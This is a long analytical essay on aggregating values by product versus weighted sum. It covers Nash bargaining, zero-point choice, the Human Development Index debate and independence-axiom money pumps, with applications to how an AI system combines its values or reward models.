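If a unit of pleasure costs 10 dollars, a kitten 1 dollar and a unit of mathematics 20 dollars, someone who maximizes a sum of these values should spend everything on kittens. The commenter proposed maximizing pleasure³ × kittens² × mathematics instead. For someone with 100 kittens and 2 units of mathematics, another kitten would raise this score by about 2 percent, while another unit of mathematics would raise it by 50 percent.

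Another participant asked why human values should form a product any more than a sum. The commenter agreed that they need not, and defended the product only as a sometimes useful approximation. The commenter added that, after applying any exponents, a product is the only rule that makes the score proportional to each value when the others stay the same. This property is elegant, but it's hard to see why anyone's values should have it.

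The product rule also has an odd consequence for spending. With exponents of 3, 2 and 1, the best plan spends half the budget on pleasure, a third on kittens and a sixth on mathematics, whatever the prices are. If mathematics became a thousand times cheaper, it would still get a sixth. Under the rule, a thousandfold rise in what a dollar buys is equivalent to measuring mathematics in a unit a thousand times smaller, and neither changes how the budget is split.

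Scale invariance is a reason to choose the product only when we have no trustworthy way to compare the units, as with utilities whose units are arbitrary. Suppose instead that the two values are the numbers of lives saved by two health programmes, and the first saves a thousand times as many lives per dollar. With equal exponents, maximising the product splits the money evenly. Maximising the sum puts it all into the first programme, which seems right if the aim is to save lives.

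### The exponents still have to come from somewhere

Nash's theorem gives each party equal weight only because it assumes symmetry, which makes the exponents equal. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that dropping symmetry while keeping Nash's other conditions allows a different exponent for each person. Economists usually interpret the exponents as bargaining power, for example in models of how firms and workers set wages. The values in an AI system have no bargaining power of their own, so the designer has to choose the exponents.

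Kalai also showed that the solutions with unequal exponents are exactly the ones we get from equal exponents when we count some parties more than once. If Jack appears twice in the list, the product becomes Bill's gain times the square of Jack's. The best plan is then to toss a coin for the knife, which lowers Bill's gain from 12 to an average of 9 and raises Jack's from 5 to an average of 6. This scores 9 × 6² = 324, while the original deal scores 12 × 5² = 300.

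A designer could easily do this by accident, for example by listing accuracy and correctness as separate values or by using two reward models trained on similar data. In the effort example with equal exponents, A and B each get half the effort. Listing A twice raises its share to two-thirds, and listing it nine times raises it to 90 percent. A weighted sum has the same weakness, since a duplicate doubles the value's weight. Taking the minimum avoids it, because repeating a number doesn't change which number is lowest.

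Exact copies of a value can simply share one exponent. It's much less clear what to do with values that overlap only partly, or with a value that could reasonably count as one or as several. In the video game example, people who want to play games usually want to play them in the world they actually live in, so games in world 1 don't make up for having none in world 5. The series therefore splits the exponent of 1/3 into five exponents of 1/15, one for games in each world. The best shares of time for work change from 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100 percent to 0, 50, 67, 75 and 80 percent. The total exponent on games is still 1/3, so the shares change only because games now count as five values instead of one.

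Giving equal weight to each person instead of each value doesn't avoid the problem. In a reply to Garrabrant's post, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines a world in which 99.99 percent of agents want only paperclips, and doubts that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips. DiGiovanni is arguing against the assumption that morality consists of satisfying everyone's goals. But the case is just as awkward for a product that gives every agent the same exponent, because paperclips would then receive 99.99 percent of the total weight.

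A designer has to choose more numbers for a product than for a weighted sum. With three values, the sum depends on two ratios between weights, since only their relative sizes matter. The product depends on two ratios between exponents and a zero point for each value, which makes five numbers.

Exponents in a product are easier for a designer to interpret than weights in a sum. A weight of 0.6 means little without the units, but an exponent of 0.6 (out of a total of 1) means the value gets at least 60 percent of its attainable maximum, if the conditions of the proportional guarantee hold. Someone who can't say how many units of helpfulness are worth one unit of safety may still be able to say what share of its maximum each should keep. This makes it easier to decide how much each value counts, but the designer has to make that decision either way.

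### What a product of values means

Multiplying a value by a constant doesn't change which option has the highest product, but other ways of rescaling can. Squaring A doubles its exponent in the product and taking its square root halves it, though a higher number still means better in both cases.

Exponentials have a more drastic effect. Suppose that r and s measure two values, and a designer converts them to eʳ and eˢ before multiplying. Since exponents add,

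eʳ × eˢ = eʳ⁺ˢ.

A larger exponent always gives a larger result, so the option with the highest product of exponentials also has the highest sum of r and s. For the options (10, 0) and (4, 4), multiplying the original numbers gives 0 and 16, so the second option ranks higher. Multiplying their exponentials gives e¹⁰ (about 22,000) and e⁸ (about 3,000), so the first option ranks higher, although it leaves the second value at zero.

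The protection disappears because e⁰ is 1, so a zero in r no longer makes the product zero. The exponential approaches zero only as r falls without limit. Scale invariance disappears too. Changing the units of eʳ still doesn't affect the ranking, but doubling r squares eʳ, which is the same as doubling the exponent on eʳ in the product. Adding a constant to r multiplies every product by the same number. In terms of r and s, the rule has all the properties of a sum.

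This can matter for reward models. In the standard model of human comparisons, the odds that people prefer one response to another are eʳ for the first response divided by eʳ for the second, where r is the reward model's score. So eʳ is a natural choice for a developer who needs positive numbers to multiply. But multiplying these numbers across several reward models makes training favour the same responses as adding the scores would, and it can sacrifice one score in the same way.

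So a designer who says that a system maximizes the product of its values has said very little until they specify how to measure each value. Nash does this with gambles. Because Jack is indifferent between the pen and an even chance of the knife, the knife is worth exactly twice as much to him as the pen, so we can't replace his utilities with their squares or exponentials and still describe the same preferences.

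It is less obvious how to do this for an AI system's values. In another reply to Garrabrant, Charlie Steiner objects that even humans don't have utility functions, and that anyone who assigns them one is choosing a model of a physical system. People can disagree about the best model, so in Steiner's view the veil of ignorance isn't as neutral as it looks. For a value such as honesty, a designer would have to judge, for example, whether going from no honest answers to 50 percent matters as much as going from 50 percent to 100. If it does, the percentage can go into the product unchanged. If the second increase matters three times as much as the first, the square of the percentage fits better, which doubles honesty's exponent in the product.

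## Where should zero be placed, and what happens if it is misplaced?

After deciding how to measure honesty, a designer still has to decide what level counts as zero. This choice doesn't affect the ranking of options under a weighted sum, but under a product, a misplaced zero can allow a value to be sacrificed, which the product was meant to prevent.

Take the unit of effort again, with a share x for A, 1 − x for B and equal exponents. Suppose the designer's measure credits A with an extra constant c, so that no A at all counts as c. The score is

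(x + c)(1 − x) = c + (1 − c)x − x²,

which is highest at x = (1 − c)/2, or at x = 0 if c is 1 or more.

| Constant c | Actual A | A as counted | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, A as counted equals B, so the result looks perfectly balanced to anyone who reads only the scores. The proportional guarantee still holds, but for the counted levels. A is guaranteed half of its counted maximum of 1 + c. When c is 1, that half is 1, which A has before receiving any effort.

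Zero is easy to misplace on rating scales. If people rate answers from 1 to 5, the worst rating is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the product unchanged. An answer rated 1 on one value and 5 on the other scores 5, and beats an answer rated 2 on both, which scores 4. Subtracting 1 from every rating changes the products to 0 and 1, so the second answer wins.

Lowering both zeros by the same amount is no safer. With exponents of 0.51 and 0.49 and a constant c added to both values, the best share for A is 0.51 + 0.02c. When c reaches 24.5, A gets everything, as it does under a sum with those weights. The logarithm is steep near zero but almost straight far above it, so a product of values that all lie far above their zeros behaves like a sum.

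### Negative values and the usual repairs

If the zero is too high, some levels fall below it, and the product can reward harm. Values of −3 and −4 have a product of 12, while 2 and 3 have a product of 6. If only A is negative and it is stuck at −3, raising B from 2 to 4 lowers the product from −6 to −12, so an optimizer would lower B. If the product uses fractional exponents, a negative value may also produce a score that is not a real number.

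One repair is clipping, which replaces every negative number with zero. This keeps the zero point where it was but treats −1 and −100 the same. If every available option has at least one negative value, they all score zero and the optimizer cannot rank them. Clipping at a small positive number such as 0.01 breaks some of these ties, but it also limits how far losing a value can lower the score. An outcome of (−100, 101) then scores 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 and beats (1, 1), which scores 1.

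Another fix is to add a constant large enough to make every number positive, which puts the zero at or below the lowest level the designer expects. If A usually lies between 0 and 1 but could fall to −10 in a rare disaster, the designer has to add at least 10. In the effort example, adding just 1 was enough to leave A with nothing.

Programmers also add a small constant inside the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Writing log(A + 0.01) moves A's zero to −0.01. If A can reach 1, its best share of effort falls only from 0.50 to 0.495. But if the designer measures A in a unit a thousand times larger, its maximum is 0.001 and the constant is ten times that maximum. A then gets no effort, even if B has the same constant. Adding the constant therefore also removes the product's scale invariance.

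The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses a similar repair when it measures inequality in schooling. Its measure is the gap between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of people's years of schooling, as a share of the ordinary mean. Because many people have no schooling, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) prescribe adding one year to everyone's total. For two people with 0 and 8 years, the adjusted numbers are 1 and 9, with a geometric mean of 3 and an ordinary mean of 5, so inequality is 40 percent. Adding 0.01 years instead would make it 93 percent.

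### Why no formula handles negative values well

Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that under three conditions no formula can keep the product's advantages and also cope with losses. Their proof concerns people's utilities, but the mathematics applies equally to the values of one agent.

Their theorem assumes a ratio scale, which *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (HDI)* (Alkire and Foster, 2010) defines as one with a natural zero and meaningful ratios. The first condition is therefore scale invariance, as in Nash's theorem. The second, weak Pareto, is that an option with more of every value ranks higher. The third, continuity, is that if one option ranks above another, it still does after small enough changes to either.

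If values can't be negative, only product rules meet these conditions. Some exponents may be zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that every value counts. To ensure that, we can require an option to rank higher whenever it has more of one value and no less of any other. When all values are positive, this leaves only products with positive exponents. If values can also be zero, no rule meets this stronger requirement together with the other two conditions. For example, a product gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same score.

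If values can also be negative, the only rules that meet the original three conditions are dictatorships, in which one value alone decides every comparison. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof, which is short when there are only two values.

Changing the units leaves (0, 0) unchanged, but it can turn any outcome with a positive A and a negative B into any other such outcome. These outcomes must therefore all rank above (0, 0), all rank below it, or all tie with it. They can't all tie with it, because some have more of both values than others. The same is true of outcomes with a negative A and a positive B.

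Suppose that both kinds rank below (0, 0). Then (0, −1) does too, because an outcome such as (0.1, −0.5) has more of both values and still ranks below (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) also ranks below (−d, 0) for a small enough positive d. By the same reasoning, (−d, 0) ranks below (0, −e) for some small positive e. But multiplying B by e turns the earlier comparison into "(0, −e) ranks below (−d, 0)", which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that the two kinds can't both rank above (0, 0). So exactly one kind ranks above (0, 0), say the kind with a positive A. Any gain in A then outweighs any loss in B, whatever their sizes. Nebel then shows that A also decides comparisons between outcomes far from zero.

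Every repair has a drawback. Adding constants makes the ranking depend on units, and raising negative values to zero makes (−1, −1) tie with (−2, −2). Nash avoided the problem by having the parties discard any deal that leaves someone below their zero point, then use the product to choose among the rest. The zero point therefore determines which deals each party can veto, as well as where their gains are measured from.

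### Where the zero could come from

Nash sets zero at the outcome where no deal is made, which is a natural choice when people bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply his solution to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargainers and use the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent. But moral theories don't actually bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The same is true of the values in an AI system. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that we can only look for a zero point, which they call the disagreement point, that makes the method give satisfactory answers.

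In the effort example, it's easy to see how much the choice matters. If the zeros are a for A and b for B, and a + b is at most 1, the product (x − a)(1 − x − b) is highest at

x = (1 + a − b)/2.

Each value gets its own zero plus half of whatever effort is left over.

| Source of the zeros | Zeros for A and B | Chosen levels of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attainable levels | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
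| A status quo that neglects B | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| A breakdown that hurts B more | 0.3 and 0 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| A default policy that favours B | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| A coin toss between all A and all B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The status quo is usually easy to observe, and setting zero there ensures that no value ends up worse off than before. But it carries existing neglect forward. In the table, B starts with 0.1 and ends with 0.25, while A gets 0.75. No effort is then left over, so repeating the calculation from the new status quo leaves both amounts unchanged.

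Placing zero at what each party would get without agreement makes sense when the parties can refuse to cooperate. But it also rewards threats. If A's side can lower what B would get without agreement from 0.3 to 0, A's share rises by 0.15, even if the threat is never carried out.

Setting zero at the worst attainable outcome requires only a list of options, without any history or outside standard. But the answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The table shows how each theory rates the four applications he has. The last two columns give the products, with equal exponents, when we measure from the lowest rating on the list.

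| Project | All species | Humans only | Product without the rat study | Product with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | **600** |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | **45** | 585 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the rat study, the lowest ratings are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins. Adding the rat study lowers the all-species theory's zero from 10 to −50, and the cash project wins instead. All the other projects now lie far above zero on that theory, so its differences between them count for less. The winner changes even though Abdullah would never fund the rat study and both theories rate the cash project at least as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest ratings only from the Pareto front, which excludes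 the rat study. This solves Abdullah's problem, but a new option on the front can still move the zero.

A default policy is a fixed point of comparison that someone chooses in advance, such as doing nothing or, for a language model, giving a reference response. It doesn't move when the options change, but whoever picks it influences the result. Garrabrant's default world would also have to be achievable, which in the effort example rules out zeros of 0.6 for both values. This requirement limits how high the zeros can be but not how low, and zeros that are too low make a product behave like a sum.

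The coin toss in the last row is an example of what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the random dictator point. Each theory's favourite option gets a probability equal to that theory's exponent, and the average result becomes the zero. Adding an option that is no theory's favourite doesn't move this point. The point is achievable if random mixtures are allowed. If no value can be negative, it gives each value at least a fraction of its maximum equal to its exponent. However, it isn't well defined when a theory has several favourites that the other theories rate differently. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a related starting point, in which each moral theory gets a share of a person's resources proportional to the person's confidence in it. When returns diminish, this can be better than a lottery by every theory's standards, since each share can go to what matters most according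 to its theory.

### Who gains when the zero moves

Under the formula for x, raising A's zero by 0.1 gives A another 0.05 and B 0.05 less. A value therefore gets more when its own zero is high and the other values' zeros are low. This gives a company team responsible for one of the values a reason to argue that anything below today's level is unacceptable.

A value can be sacrificed despite a large exponent if its zero is set far too low. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a common-sense moral theory and 1 percent confident in one that puts insect suffering above almost everything else. They can follow either theory or mix the two, and on each theory's own scale the available results run from 0 to 1. If each theory's zero is set at its worst available result, the common-sense theory gets 0.99. If the common-sense theory's zero is set c units lower, it gets 0.99 − 0.01c, which reaches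 0 when c is 99. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this kind of control by the less likely theory as a possible form of fanaticism, and they give the general condition for it. The zero must be far below the worst available result for the theory the person is more confident in, but only slightly below it for the other.

A zero at the worst imaginable outcome could easily meet this condition. Most everyday choices barely change how far a value such as human survival is from its worst imaginable level. All the available options therefore score as nearly perfect on that scale, and the product gives little weight to the differences between them.

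### The Human Development Index

UNDP faced these choices when it redesigned its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one score for each country. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of the three components. That year UNDP switched to the geometric mean, so that good results on one component would no longer offset poor results on another at a constant rate.

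Each component of the Human Development Index is the distance from a fixed minimum, divided by the distance from that minimum to a fixed maximum. For income, UNDP first takes logarithms. The minimum is the zero point, and in a geometric mean the maximum only sets the scale. In 2010 the minimums were 20 years of life, no schooling and an income of 163 dollars a year, which was the lowest on record for any country (Zimbabwe in 2008).

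The 2025 edition keeps the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years, because no country had a lower figure in the twentieth century, and the minimum for schooling at zero, because societies can survive without formal education. It sets the income minimum at 100 dollars because official statistics miss much of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves.

Critics soon noticed that the new formula lowered the scores of countries near a minimum. *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, listed Zimbabwe, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the countries that lost most from the switch. Their incomes were very low compared with their health and education, and earlier reports had celebrated countries of this kind.

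The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked out how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy if the index were to stay the same. With income Y and life expectancy L, the effective weights give this amount as

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20),

where ln is the natural logarithm. As income approaches 163 dollars, ln(Y/163) approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, put it at 0.51 dollars in Zimbabwe, 5.51 dollars in Liberia and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. A policy that cost Zimbabweans a year of life but raised their average income by 52 cents a year would have counted as human development.

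Ravallion mainly blames the geometric mean. With the same minimums and maximums, an ordinary average would make a year of life worth about 10 percent of income in every country, or roughly 18 dollars in Zimbabwe. But the zero point also matters. If the income minimum had been 100 dollars, the geometric mean would have made a year of life in Zimbabwe worth about 3.70 dollars, seven times as much as with the actual minimum.

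In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling, or an income of 240 dollars to catch up with the next-lowest country. The product favours raising whichever value is closest to zero, as its supporters want. That would be sensible if people couldn't survive on 163 dollars a year, the income that the index counts as zero. But Zimbabweans had lived through a year at that recorded income, and their life expectancy was 47, so Ravallion has good reason to call this minimum "arguably too high".

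Rodríguez (2010), the index's head of research, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that critics were misreading the index. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not the value of a life, so the huge differences in trade-offs show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also argued that the switch had changed Africa's position only slightly. The region's average index was 62.3 percent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one.

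Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, argued that UNDP was inconsistent in calling the new formula's trade-offs irrelevant, because it had dropped the old formula over its constant trade-offs. Ravallion added that the weight on life expectancy itself had fallen in poor countries, so the pattern wasn't due only to income mattering less in rich ones.

Rodríguez's defence works better for an index that describes countries than for a score that someone tries to maximize. The two formulas rank existing countries almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But a government trying to raise its score would follow the formula's trade-offs, whatever the index was meant to measure. In Zimbabwe, under the new formula, that would have meant pursuing income almost regardless of the harm to health.

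Ravallion agreed that the old formula needed replacing, but preferred an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. Like the sum of square roots, this index allows a finite gain in the other components to make up for losing one entirely. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's index has more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

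## Is it coherent to maximize a product of values under uncertainty?

Even if the zero point of each value is set correctly, maximizing a product can conflict with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. An agent that multiplies the averages of its values may prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain, which the standard theory doesn't allow.

### Why the standard theory leads to a sum

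The theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out four conditions on preferences among lotteries, which are options whose results depend on chance. Three require a ranking that covers every lottery and has no cycles or sudden jumps. The fourth, the independence axiom, is that mixing the same third option into two lotteries with the same probability shouldn't change which one you prefer. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a ticket that gives you tea on heads to one that gives you coffee on heads, as long as both give you the same thing on tails.

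Anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if they give each outcome a number, its utility, and choose the lottery with the highest average utility, so a lottery can never score higher than the best outcome it might produce.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi applied this theory to groups. His theorem has three conditions, which Greaves states precisely in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the standard theory and that the overall ranking does too. The third, ex ante Pareto, is that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. If all three conditions hold, the overall ranking must follow a weighted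 sum of each person's average utility.

A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) shows why. It gives each person an average of 2, so by ex ante Pareto it must tie with a certain (2, 2). Under the standard theory, the toss scores the average of what (4, 0) and (0, 4) score. The overall utility of (2, 2) must therefore be halfway between the utilities of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the same holds for the midpoint of any two outcomes. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, has this property. A product lacks it because it gives 0 to both (4, 0) and (0, 4) but 4 to (2, 2).

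The argument works equally well if we replace the people with one agent's values. A product of averages satisfies ex ante Pareto, at least while every average is positive, but violates independence. An average of products satisfies independence but violates ex ante Pareto. For example, it ranks a policy that always yields 0.4 of each value above one that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the alternating policy averages 0.5 of each.

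Critics have attacked every part of Harsanyi's case. Greaves describes some who doubt that an overall ranking has to obey the standard theory, and others who reject ex ante Pareto because they think equality matters in itself. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the utilities in the theorem come from choices among lotteries and may not measure well-being.

Their objection suggests a way to keep the product, which is to make each value's utility the logarithm of its level. Harsanyi's weighted sum is then the logarithm of a product, averaged over the possible outcomes. This version meets all three conditions as long as all levels are positive, but it is extremely cautious near zero. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a value entirely has an average logarithm of minus infinity, so it ranks below a policy that guarantees a tiny amount of every value.

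### When a coin toss beats both outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's theorem gives society no reason to prefer a fair lottery. Segal illustrates this in *Randomization and Fairness* with one kidney and two patients, each of whom gets a utility of 1 from receiving it and 0 otherwise. Giving it to either patient produces a sum of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an average utility of one half, so the sum is still 1. But the toss raises the product of the averages from 0 to 0.25.

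According to Segal, Harsanyi replied that a lottery doesn't make the result equal, since one patient still ends up without a kidney. He added that whoever tosses the coin is free to ignore how it lands.

An agent that gives up independence can still satisfy weaker conditions. Segal and Larry Epstein replaced independence with the requirement that a society indifferent between two options doesn't care which one a biased coin favors. They proved that if society also prefers randomizing, the score must be built from people's average utilities, their squares and the products of pairs. The product of two positive values with equal exponents has this form.

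With three values, swapping the probabilities of two options with equal products can change a lottery's score, meaning the product of the expected values. The options (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1) both have a product of 4, but a lottery between them scores 5.36 if the first has a 25 percent chance and 5.08 if it has a 75 percent chance.

### Atlanta or Boston

Garrabrant, who makes the case for geometric averaging, rejects the independence axiom and defends this with a story about a married couple. Alice and Bob are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job offer in California. These utilities fit the story:

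| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Without California, Boston wins by 3 to 2. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance of the offer, which they would accept. They still need a fallback in case it doesn't come.

| Fallback | Bob's average | Alice's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | **9.84** |
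| Boston | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 8.6 |

The couple now prefers Atlanta. Both plans contain the same chance of California, so by independence that chance shouldn't affect the choice between the other two cities. It does because the product depends on the percentage change in each person's average utility. When California is likely, choosing Atlanta as the fallback lowers Bob's average by less than 5 percent and raises Alice's by 20 percent. Without California, it would cut Bob's utility by two-thirds and double Alice's. With these numbers, any chance of California above one in nine reverses the choice.

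### Charging the couple to switch

Suppose the offer doesn't come. The couple must choose between Atlanta and Boston, and Boston once again has the higher product. Someone offers to switch their plan to Boston for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.1. Boston's product after the fee is 2.9 × 0.9 = 2.61, which is more than Atlanta's 2, so they pay. They could have had Boston without the fee by making it their fallback.

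This is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* tests a supposed requirement of rationality by checking whether people who violate it would end up paying to get what they could have had at no cost, despite having foreseen every offer. Such exploitation is a practical concern for AI systems because, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports, sequences of trades can extract value from large language models.

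Whether Alice and Bob lose money depends on how they treat their own plans. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three kinds of agent.

| Agent | What the couple does | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans on Atlanta, then pays to switch | 8.41 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the switch and plans on Boston | 8.6 |
| Resolute | Plans on Atlanta and sticks to it | **9.84** |

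Garrabrant replies that the couple should be resolute and stick with Atlanta. They chose it because Bob did so well in the cases where the offer came, and those cases still matter after the offer falls through. Even if they had never discussed a fallback, Garrabrant would have them follow the plan they would have made. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that such an agent has to keep track of its strategy and can't treat each decision in isolation.

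Being resolute means giving up what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes the economist Mark Machina's response to arguments of this kind. He says they assume what is in dispute, because they rely on consequentialism, which is essentially independence applied over time. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but the couple still needs a reason to keep to a plan they would no longer choose.

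Bradley and Stefánsson offer such a defence for fair lotteries. They argue that a chance of receiving a good can be valuable in itself, even to someone who doesn't win. Ignoring the result of the coin toss would take that benefit away. Tossing again whenever the first patient wins would also be unfair, because the first patient's chance would fall to a quarter while the second's rose to three quarters. A fair-minded person therefore has a reason to follow the first toss. Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to people who violate independence because they dislike risk, since a risk that has already passed gives them no reason to choose differently now.

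This defence works better for a product of different people's interests than for a product of one agent's values. A patient may care about having had a fair chance at a kidney, but an agent's answer is no more accurate because a fair lottery could have favoured accuracy over safety. The better reason for an AI agent to be resolute is that its designer judges it by its average results over many cases, and sticking to the plan improves those averages.

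A resolute agent also has to decide when its plan starts. Suppose that a year ago Alice had an even chance of getting a job in another city, which would have given her 10 and Bob 1, but she didn't get it. If the couple's plan starts before that chance, Boston becomes the better fallback, by 26.4 to 25.76. Their present options are the same either way, and it's hard to see what would make one starting point correct.

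### One utility function for the couple

In the discussion of Garrabrant's argument, one critic proposed keeping independence and letting the couple's utilities depend on whether Bob got the offer. Atlanta after a failed application would then be a different outcome from Atlanta with no application, and the couple could rank them differently. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a similar move for coin tosses, where the description of the outcome includes each person's chances. They note that this satisfies consequentialism formally but perhaps not in spirit.

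Recording whether the offer came isn't enough, though. When it doesn't come, the fallback that maximizes the product is Boston if the offer's probability was 5 percent and Atlanta if it was 80 percent. A single utility function that covers every case would have to include the probability of an offer that never came.

The task is much easier for a single decision. After choosing Atlanta as their fallback, Alice and Bob can use the product to choose weights and then decide by the weighted sum alone. One unit for Alice counts as much as seven for Bob, so California scores 17, Atlanta 15 and Boston 10. They will accept the job if it comes and otherwise go to Atlanta, and they will refuse to pay for a switch to Boston.

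*Geometric UDT* applies a similar idea to an AI that is unsure what people value. The name refers to updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks a policy in advance and doesn't revise it as evidence arrives. In the paper's example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI will soon find out which. Utility under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI would have made if the other had been true. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, so always making them has an expected utility of 100, compared with 95 for making whatever people turn out to value. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

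*Geometric UDT* treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain made before the evidence arrives. The AI chooses the policy with the highest product of gains, where each hypothesis's gain is measured from what it would get if the AI simply learned from the evidence. That policy also maximizes expected utility under some other set of starting probabilities, so it obeys the standard theory. The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because one can gain only if the other loses. Every policy that leaves both at least as well off then has a product of zero.

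### Side payments

Another objection is that the Atlanta plan is wasteful, because Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Suppose money can move utility between them one for one. If they go to Boston and Bob pays Alice 1.5, he ends up with 1.5 and she with 2.5. In Atlanta, he would have had only 1 and she only 2.

But the product rule also favours this arrangement once it is an option. With Boston and the payment as the fallback, the averages are 8.3 and 1.3, and their product is 10.79. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the sum and then share it. The example assumes that they can't, which is why it involves such a large decision. An AI agent can't make payments between its values, but it may be able to shift effort between them, and its options should include doing so.

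### Choices that lower every average

An agent that maximizes the product of two values separately at each choice can end up with less of both on average. Suppose a coin toss decides its options. On heads it can have (4, 4) or (7, 2), and on tails (4, 4) or (2, 7). After the toss, the agent picks (4, 4) either way, because the equal option has a product of 16 and the unequal one 14. Each value therefore averages 4. If the agent had planned before the toss to take the unequal option either way, each value would have averaged 4.5.

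Philosophers know this problem from ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people with lower expected well-being. In both cases, the agent can avoid the loss by committing to a plan before the toss. But this doesn't help if one agent handles heads and another handles tails, and each plans only from the start of its own task, because both will then choose (4, 4).

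Commitment also weakens the protection the product was supposed to give. After heads, a resolute agent picks (7, 2) over (4, 4), which leaves the second value at 2 instead of 4. If the unequal options were (9, 0) and (0, 9), their averages would still be 4.5 each. The resolute agent would then leave one value at zero every time, even though (4, 4) was available.

### A procedure instead of a preference

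A critic in the same discussion accepted that groups may have practical reasons to use a rule like the couple's, but wanted to call it a collective decision rule rather than a preference. Committees and courts often follow rules that would look inconsistent if they were one person's preferences. If the product is a procedure for dividing influence fairly, its conflict with independence need not be a mistake.

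Treating the product as a procedure rather than a preference is reasonable for Alice and Bob, who each have preferences of their own apart from it. It helps less with an AI trained to maximize the product. Whatever we call the score, the AI may still accept offers that leave it worse off, or need to remember its plan to avoid them.

### Multiplying before averaging

An average of products avoids most of these difficulties. It gives each outcome a fixed score and averages the scores, as the standard theory requires. For Alice and Bob, the plan with Boston as the fallback scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, and the plan with Atlanta scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Boston also scores higher than Atlanta when California is not an option, so the couple won't want to change its plan later. It also doesn't need to remember past chances or use a special starting point.

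The objection about side payments can still apply. An average of products ranks (4, 4) above (8, 1), even when a payment of 3.5 could turn (8, 1) into (4.5, 4.5).

This version violates ex ante Pareto. In the heads-or-tails example, it chooses (4, 4) both before and after the toss, which is consistent but leaves both averages at 4 when they could have been 4.5. Tossing a coin for the kidney also has no benefit under this version, since the product is zero whoever wins.

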